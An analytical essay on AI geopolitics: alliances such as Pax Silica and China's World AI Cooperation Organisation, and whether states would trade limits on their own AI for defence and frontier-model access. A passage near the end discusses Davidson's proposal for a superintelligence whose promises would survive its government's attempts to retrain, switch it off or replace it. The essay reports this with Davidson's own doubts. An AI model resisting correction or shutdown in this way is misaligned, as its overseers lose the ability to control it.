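If the request only determines who tests the models first, Britain loses some time but keeps its role. But a long American review could have the same effect as a refusal, because AISI's tests are most useful before a model is released. AISI has no legal right to the models. Companies share them voluntarily, so a request from Washington is enough to make them stop.

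### China's offer and Washington's warning

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. A year later, governments including those of Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan met in Shanghai to sign up as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China presents it as open to all, and members hope for a say in setting AI standards, but cheap open models are probably a bigger attraction for many of them. China has also given official grants or loans for projects that involve AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, a university research group cited by Business Standard.

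China's open models give Beijing less control over the countries that use them than hosted American models give Washington. A government that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. China could still stop publishing new models or withhold loans, and a country that relies on Chinese engineers to run its systems would be more exposed to Chinese pressure.

Kazakhstan belongs to both groupings. Its AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, then to Shanghai three weeks later for the signing ceremony. Both powers want the country's critical minerals and cheap electricity. Kazakhstan has agreed to an investment of up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley". Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, says it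 is considering joining the Chinese organisation too.

The State Department has warned against this, saying in a statement quoted by Business Standard that no member could count as trusted if it was also "substantively engaging" in initiatives with "a competing vision" for the technology. The condition does not appear in the San Francisco Declaration, and the department did not define substantive engagement, so Washington would decide case by case. If it enforced the warning, Pax Silica would begin to resemble a sphere of influence in Lake's sense. Kazakhstan was still listed as a signatory in November. It was not among the ten that signed in San Francisco, but neither were most other members, including Germany and the European Union.

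China seems to make no such demand, since it accepted Kazakhstan only weeks after the country joined Pax Silica. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the two powers differ because China must win over third countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a strong network of allies.

### Whether any agreement joins AI access to defence

| Measure | Offered | Asked | Limit on the partner's own AI development | Defence promise |
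|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | Chips, with a cap for most countries | Security standards; alignment with US export controls for a larger share | Yes, through the cap on chips | No |
| US–Emirati AI deal, 2025 | Chips and a 5-gigawatt campus | Investment, aligned security rules, no diversion of technology | No direct limit | No |
| US chip approval for Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Up to 35,000 advanced chips | Security and reporting | No direct limit | No |
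| American AI Exports Program, 2025–26 | Complete AI systems with help in financing them | Purchase of the package | No | No |
| Pax Silica Declaration, 2025 | Cooperation, and an effort to give access to AI | Protection of supply chains and technology | No | No |
| AI declaration, June 2026 | A shared policy on AI growth | Lighter regulation | No | No |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Working groups | Shared definitions of what to protect | No | No |
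| Wider access to Mythos, 2026 | A model for finding security flaws | Acceptance that Washington can withdraw it | No | No |
| US request on testing, September 2026 | Nothing new | That AISI wait for American tests | No, but it delays British testing | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation, 2026 | A voice in AI standards | Membership, apparently without exclusivity | No | No |

No published agreement from 2025 or 2026 gives a state a promise of defence in return for limits on its AI development. The only measure that would have limited most partners' computing power was a rule that the United States imposed alone, without any promise of defence, and then withdrew.

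Saudi Arabia came closest to receiving both benefits together. During Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025, the two governments signed a Strategic Defense Agreement and a separate AI partnership. The defence agreement fell short of a treaty commitment to fight for Saudi Arabia, and neither government said that one agreement depended on the other. Negotiators may well have linked them privately, since governments usually prepare such visits as a package. The published terms restrict how Saudi Arabia may use American chips but do not forbid it to develop frontier AI.

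Qatar received a stronger promise in October 2025. After an Israeli air strike on Doha, Trump said in an executive order that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. Qatar joined Pax Silica three months later. The order does not mention AI, and a later president could revoke it unilaterally.

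Japan, South Korea and most of NATO's European members had American security guarantees decades before anyone offered them AI, and they have kept the right to build their own models. Kazakhstan buys technology from American and Chinese companies, but its formal defence guarantee comes from the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, an alliance led by Russia.

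## Whether a bargain of protection and AI access for control would hold

No government has yet given a client state both defence and frontier AI in exchange for control over that state's AI. Researchers and an AI company's chief executive have proposed similar bargains, and older exchanges of autonomy for protection suggest where such a bargain would be weak.

In the full version of this bargain, the patron promises to defend the client state against attack and to let the client's government and companies use its best models, perhaps at the same price and on the same day as the patron's own companies. In return, the client accepts limits on its own AI. It might cap training compute (the total amount of calculation used to train a model), let foreign inspectors check what the chips in its data centres are doing, or agree to use only models that run on the patron's servers.

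These limits affect the client in different ways. Under a cap, the client can still train smaller models, and its engineers keep their skills. Inspection exposes company secrets and gives the patron early warning if the client breaks a cap, though it forbids nothing by itself. Relying entirely on the patron's servers leaves the client most vulnerable to a cutoff.

### Offers to states that hold back

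Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed something close to this bargain in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the United States to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in a government-led project with a few close allies. This group would then offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with many other states and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those states would give up rival projects and accept restrictions on AI with military uses. A promise not to attack is weaker than a promise to defend. The bargain would make the other states safer, but part of the threat it reduced would come from the group making the offer.

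*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, proposes an alliance of states. Its members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining either commitment. The benefits could include cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, or cash. A state that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips and cloud computing.

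The plan includes no defence guarantee, and members could build frontier models that met the safety standards. It would require the United States to regulate its own companies, which makes it less hierarchical than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Still, the states that control the chips would have most of the power to punish. O'Keefe suggests that allies may want formal procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states".

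He also sees a difficulty in sharing the benefits, because a country that receives chips and model weights can leave the agreement and keep them, much as Iran kept its American reactor after its revolution. Access to a hosted model avoids this but leaves the client with nothing if the patron breaks its word.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, slow its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support, until even its adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* similarly argues for a commanding democratic lead and urges policymakers to tighten controls on chips for Chinese developers and stop those developers from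 copying American models. Anthropic competes with them, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that the entente would be racing to build something nobody knows how to control, and that everyone would lose, including the winner. He wanted each great power to restrain its own companies for its own safety and develop controllable AI tools instead. If he is right, a client that gives up its own project in return for a share in the patron's is no safer, because the most dangerous project continues.

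Tegmark and Amodei disagree mainly about whether developers can learn to control very capable AI before they build it. If developers can, Tegmark's objection is weak. Either way, it is not a reason against limiting the clients' AI, because the patron would face the same limits under his argument.

### What a patron would want to control

A patron has little reason to offer a state anything for giving up what it could not do anyway. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts American AI computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Such counts miss many private data centres, but the United States had nearly 14 times as much as the rest of the G7, so its lead would remain large even if the counts were well off. The United States could stop most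 allies from reaching the AI frontier by withholding chips, without promising them anything.

A patron gains more from controlling a client whose choices could harm it. The client might let China use its American chips, or guard a data centre so badly that thieves could steal a model's weights. Both dangers call for security rules rather than a cap on training, and Washington asked the Emirates for such rules in 2025. A cap makes sense if the patron fears that an ally's own models could cause harm, by accident or through misuse.

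AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that great powers can restrict access to their best AI systems if AI's main value to them is military. If its main value is economic, a lead is worth little until AI spreads through the economy, and ideally to allies too.

A patron that sees AI mainly as a weapon wants to restrict its clients but does not want to share its best models with them. A patron that sees AI mainly as a source of growth wants customers and has little reason to restrict them. Neither view favours the full bargain, in which clients accept control in return for protection and AI access. That bargain works only if AI is both dangerous enough to restrict and valuable enough to share, and if the patron can share the benefits without spreading the danger.

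Eisenhower could share nuclear power while withholding nuclear weapons, at least in part, because a power reactor and a bomb are separate machines. The same AI model may repair software for one user and attack it for another. A supplier can add safeguards to the version it sells abroad, but the American cutoff of June 2026 began because officials feared that users could get around such safeguards.

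Some evidence suggests that Washington wants more than customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, from the State Department to the 35 governments that had signed its AI statement in June. The draft says that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a joint AI project among American allies. But the draft is undated, and Reuters could not find out whether the department would send it. It also asks for exclusivity, which is different from asking a state to stop training models.

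Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that American leadership in frontier AI creates only a narrow, and probably shrinking, opportunity to shape how the technology spreads. That gives Washington a reason to make an offer soon. A patron that expects its advantage to fade might offer generous terms now in exchange for commitments that will outlast that advantage, as Ikenberry's victorious states do. It would have reason to wait if it expected its lead to grow.

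### What access is worth to a client

A client should value access to the best models by how much better they are than what it could use otherwise. Suppose a year's use of the best model is worth 10 to the client, and a year's use of the best free model is worth 8. Access is worth only 2, so the client should accept limits on its own AI only if it would lose less than 2 from them. If the free model were worth 3, the client would accept losses of up to 7.

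In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says open models lag the frontier by about four months. Brookings describes Chinese open models as near the frontier and very cheap. For most offices and factories, a four-month delay hardly matters. The interview gives the example of a company that discovers a new material a few months before its European rivals, when all of them would need two years to manufacture a product.

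However, the same lag matters more when progress is faster. Suppose the best models' ability, by some measure, doubles every eight months. A model four months behind then has about 71 per cent of the leader's ability. That share falls to 50 per cent if ability doubles every four months, and to 25 per cent if it doubles every two.

Leicht also expects the lag to grow. Open developers often learn from frontier models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and they cannot do this without access to the stronger model. The leading companies also use their own best models to develop the next ones. Leicht's four-month figure comes from a period when almost anyone could pay to use most frontier models, so it is a poor guide to how long the lag would be if governments restricted access.

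Defence differs from ordinary business because a government whose software has flaws that only the newest models can find is in danger as soon as an enemy gets such a model. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht warns that countries may come to need near-frontier AI to resist attacks while the governments that control it keep it to themselves. In that case, AI access would be part of the security guarantee.

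### Who might accept

Japan, South Korea and most of Europe already have American protection without any limit on their AI, so offering them a guarantee would not reward them. The United States would have to threaten to withdraw its protection, as it implicitly did over South Korea's nuclear programme. Such a threat over a training run would be hard to believe, because if the United States carried it out, it would lose its bases and some of its chip suppliers.

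States without a defence treaty have more to gain from such a bargain. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have money, dangerous neighbours and no formal American defence commitment of the kind Japan has. Chatham House considers alignment with an AI superpower the most rational choice for some states, including those that face acute threats or have little technical capacity. They get the best technology quickly without paying to develop it. But they can do little if the superpower's priorities change, and they may have to adopt its standards even if they would prefer others.

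*Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, its closest partner. The paper concludes that dependence gives a middle power access but also exposes it to coercion.

China can supply AI to a state that quarrels with Washington, but it cannot replace American protection for every state. Japan could use Chinese models, but it could hardly rely on China for defence, because China is the country it wants to be defended against. The United States could therefore get more from Japan by offering AI access and defence together than by offering AI alone. A Central Asian or Gulf state has a wider choice, because China does not threaten it in the same way.

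Some clients could also threaten the supply of chips. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. If those allies acted together, they could seriously damage the American AI industry.

The countries with the most control over chipmaking are among those that most need American help. Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of advanced AI chips, and its obvious alternative customer, China, threatens to invade it. Brookings notes that American export law also reaches some foreign chipmaking equipment. It advises middle powers against using their position as leverage, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The implicit threat to disrupt supply may still protect them, since Washington knows how much damage a broken supply chain would do.

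### Carnegie's four worlds

The value of the bargain depends heavily on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the possibilities using two variables: the speed of progress at the frontier, and the "frontier premium", or the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

They call fast progress with a large gap "Chokepoint World". The table shows which combinations they call "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Its last column applies their two variables to the bargain.

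| World | Progress | Gap | Prospects for the bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Clients want access most, but the patron has most reason to refuse it |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Clients will give up something for better access, and the patron can afford to grant it |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Clients can get good models elsewhere and mainly need to adopt them quickly |
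| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Access is worth little, so clients will give up little for it |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one or a few companies have AI systems that others can't easily copy, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. US security agencies push to limit who can use models far more capable than Mythos. Allied governments may get some access, but the public will not. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best choice for some middle powers may be to secure a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

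The bargain therefore looks most workable when the gap is large but progress is slow. But the Carnegie paper notes that the world may move from one scenario to another, and this could happen after a client has signed. The paper adds that the size of the gap and the speed of progress are partly linked, because rapid progress through ever more computing power also favours the leading country. If progress sped up, a client that had closed its own laboratories in return for access would find the patron keener to restrict that access just when the client needed it most.

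### Leicht's plan for a shared frontier model

A client state that built its own frontier model would not have to worry about access. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that no single middle power could pay for this or resist American pressure alone, so he proposes a joint project costing roughly $500 billion over four years. It would operate like a private company, and each government would appoint a senior official as its liaison.

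| Item | Estimated cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power before the new data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht warns that his figures might be off by a lot, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class would be needed, and they would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. He estimates in the interview that each six months of delay adds around $100 billion.

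The project would need American chips from the start, and the United States could refuse to sell them. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocks the sales. He hopes that Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and wants more customers, would lobby for the project. He calls this a highly risky bet. The members would be demanding only continued sales, which is more modest than demanding access to American models, but the threat would use up their best source of leverage.

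Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need the security guarantees of their existing alliances. The United States could also offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls to leave. Clients in a hub-and-spoke system are similarly vulnerable to separate offers. Leicht wants members to commit most of the money and staff irrevocably in advance.

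He concludes that it will probably not happen. A finance ministry would have to borrow enormous sums for a project that might fail and has no clear customers, and the sums on offer are much smaller. According to Brookings, the European Commission opened a tender in July 2026 for large AI data centres with up to €10 billion of public money, while five American companies may spend over $700 billion on infrastructure that year.

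Leicht also rejects a cheaper project that would stay a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if Washington restricts frontier AI and the frontier matters, a second-best model is not enough, and that if Washington does not restrict it, a country should buy American models and save the money. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

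Leicht's all-or-nothing argument is too strong for ordinary bargaining, because a client with a model worth 8 will give up less for access to one worth 10 than a client with no model will. He concedes that followers reduce American leverage a little. His argument fits better when the patron can demand everything, because in the earlier example of the disarmed client, keeping half an army did not reduce the patron's maximum demand.

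Brookings recommends a middle course, in which Europe, Japan and South Korea share some large training runs and concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids. But Noetra, Japan's project to build models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States would keep some control over it.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

O'Keefe, Aschenbrenner and Amodei all drew on Atoms for Peace, so their proposals depend partly on how well the comparison with nuclear technology holds.

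**Detection.** A project of the size Leicht describes would be easy to find, because it would use as much electricity as several large power stations produce. Checking a cap on training is much harder. If a treaty limited a training run to 10²⁶ operations and each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a data centre with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 116 days, and one with 100,000 in less than 12.

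An inspector therefore needs to know how the chips were used as well as how many there are. The same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, so checking their use is much harder than counting fuel rods. O'Keefe describes early proposals for chips that could report or restrict their own use, but he says nobody knows how well they would resist a well-funded adversary. He also notes that nuclear inspection took decades to develop.

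Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A cap that keeps a client far from today's frontier might let it build a dangerous model in a few years, so the patron would have to keep asking for a lower cap, reopening the bargain each time.

A provider can cut off a hosted AI model the same day it decides to, whereas a nuclear reactor can usually run for a year or more between fuel deliveries, which gives a government time to negotiate. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes a similar danger with satellites. In 2022, Ukrainian naval drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in Crimea because Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, had decided not to activate the service there.

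A patron can cut off access to its AI models quickly, which makes its threats more effective but its protection less reliable. A client that used those models to run its air defences could lose both its ally and part of its own defence in one quarrel. The patron can also restore access within hours, so it may be tempted to use a cutoff in disputes too minor to justify a fuel embargo.

**Civilian value.** The most glaring difference, according to O'Keefe, is that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. The Emirates could give up enrichment with little economic loss because they can buy reactor fuel abroad. A country that accepted a cap on training could still use AI, but it might lose an industry, the skills that go with it and the freedom to build models for its own language or army. But the more a country's economy depends on AI, the more it will give up to keep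 its supply.

Private companies build frontier AI, unlike the first nuclear weapons, which governments built. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that these companies hold most of the knowledge of how to develop new models and of the models' strengths and weaknesses. A government that promises an ally access to AI therefore depends on a company to deliver it.

In an interview, Leicht advises middle powers to offer AI companies the data centres they badly need in return for the same commercial access that American customers get. The companies would then have reason to lobby against a cutoff. They might succeed when officials disagree, but American companies obeyed the order of June 2026. Gupta reports that the imaging company Planet Labs also withheld its pictures of the war in Iran at the White House's request.

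O'Keefe expects his plan to work best if private companies do most of the AI development, because governments may find it harder to regulate their own military projects than to regulate companies. That condition becomes less likely as AI becomes more important to defence.

### The Vassal's Wager

So far the patron has needed something from its clients, such as chips, bases or customers. It might no longer need its clients once it has a decisive lead, one large enough to defeat any opponent. Some who expect AI to bring such a lead use the term "Vassal's Wager" for siding with a superpower in the hope that it wins.

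The bargain would hold only if the patron develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a major war with rivals who see that they are about to lose, and then chooses to respect the client, which could not resist. If the chances of these are 60, 80, 80 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 19 per cent.

This figure makes the wager look worse than it is, because refusing would not remove most of the dangers. A neutral country would also suffer from a war between great powers or an AI that nobody controlled. If the United States won the race anyway, a country that had refused the bargain would face the same dominant state without any promise from it. The argument gives middle powers a strong reason to try to prevent the race, but a weaker reason to stay neutral once it has begun.

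The patron's promise would be in serious doubt. In the earlier two-period example, the patron kept its promise only if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Past patrons feared that breaking their promises would provoke revolts, help a rival recruit their clients, and alarm their other allies. A patron with a decisive lead would have no serious rival and no ally whose help mattered, and AI might do much of the policing of a resentful population. The patron's own laws and voters could still restrain it, but the client would have no control over either.

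The patron might also be content to leave its clients alone, or it may never gain a decisive lead. Segal writes that superintelligence is "not a given" and that some AI researchers are sceptical of it. If progress levels off, the patron will still need markets and suppliers, and the bargain will look more like familiar alliances.

### Davidson's remedies and his doubts

Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, takes the decisive lead seriously and asks how middle powers could survive it. He advises them to help the United States compete with China and to insist in return on equal access to AI for their armed forces as well as their companies. He advises against building frontier models themselves because they would struggle to catch up.

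Davidson's first remedy is for middle powers to keep as much leverage as possible. They could host secure data centres for AI companies, buy large shares in those companies, and build the factories and robots that AI needs to be useful. He says they should also keep any nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, and be willing to side with China if the United States denies them access to AI. He admits that selling chips to China instead is far from what most politicians would consider today.

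This last threat, to turn to China for AI, conflicts with the allies' need for protection. Britain might survive a break with Washington, but China is the state from which Taiwan and Japan most want protection. Davidson's plan therefore suits Britain and France, which are far from China and have their own nuclear weapons, better than it suits the Asian allies whose chips matter most.

His second remedy would give allies kill switches to disable American data centres if the United States withdrew their access to AI. The allies would continue to supply chips, and they could punish the United States if it broke the agreement once it no longer needed them.

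Data centres are vulnerable. Gupta reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates during the war that began in February 2026. But the United States could hide spare computing power, keep copies of its models elsewhere, or use its AI to defeat the switches. A false alarm could also start a war between allies. And the United States would have to agree to the arrangement while it still needed allied chips, which is when its allies might be least willing to demand it. Davidson expects the idea to become realistic only once governments fully understand what advanced AI could do.

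Davidson proposes that, if the middle powers lose their leverage anyway, the United States build a superintelligence that refuses to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The same AI could also guarantee them continued access to frontier models. They might become relatively poor, but their citizens could still be rich by today's standards and free from American control. He thinks Washington might accept this because ruling other countries is not one of its important goals. In return, it would get economic cooperation, and its allies would not attack its data centres.

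Davidson has serious doubts about this remedy. A binding promise would have to survive every US attempt to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or destroy its data centres. He calls this an "insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI", and American voters might agree. The hand-off would also make the danger Tegmark fears much worse if the AI's goals were wrong.

To verify the promise, allies would need to know both how the United States trained the AI and that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Davidson compares judging the second to predicting the winner of a civil war. He thinks a gradual handover is more realistic. Middle powers could begin by asking to see the rules that govern AI in the American government and by pressing for military AI that obeys international law. They should start early, because their leverage will shrink as the United States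 pulls ahead. But a gradual handover would have no clear moment when the promise became binding, so they would not know when they could safely give up that leverage.
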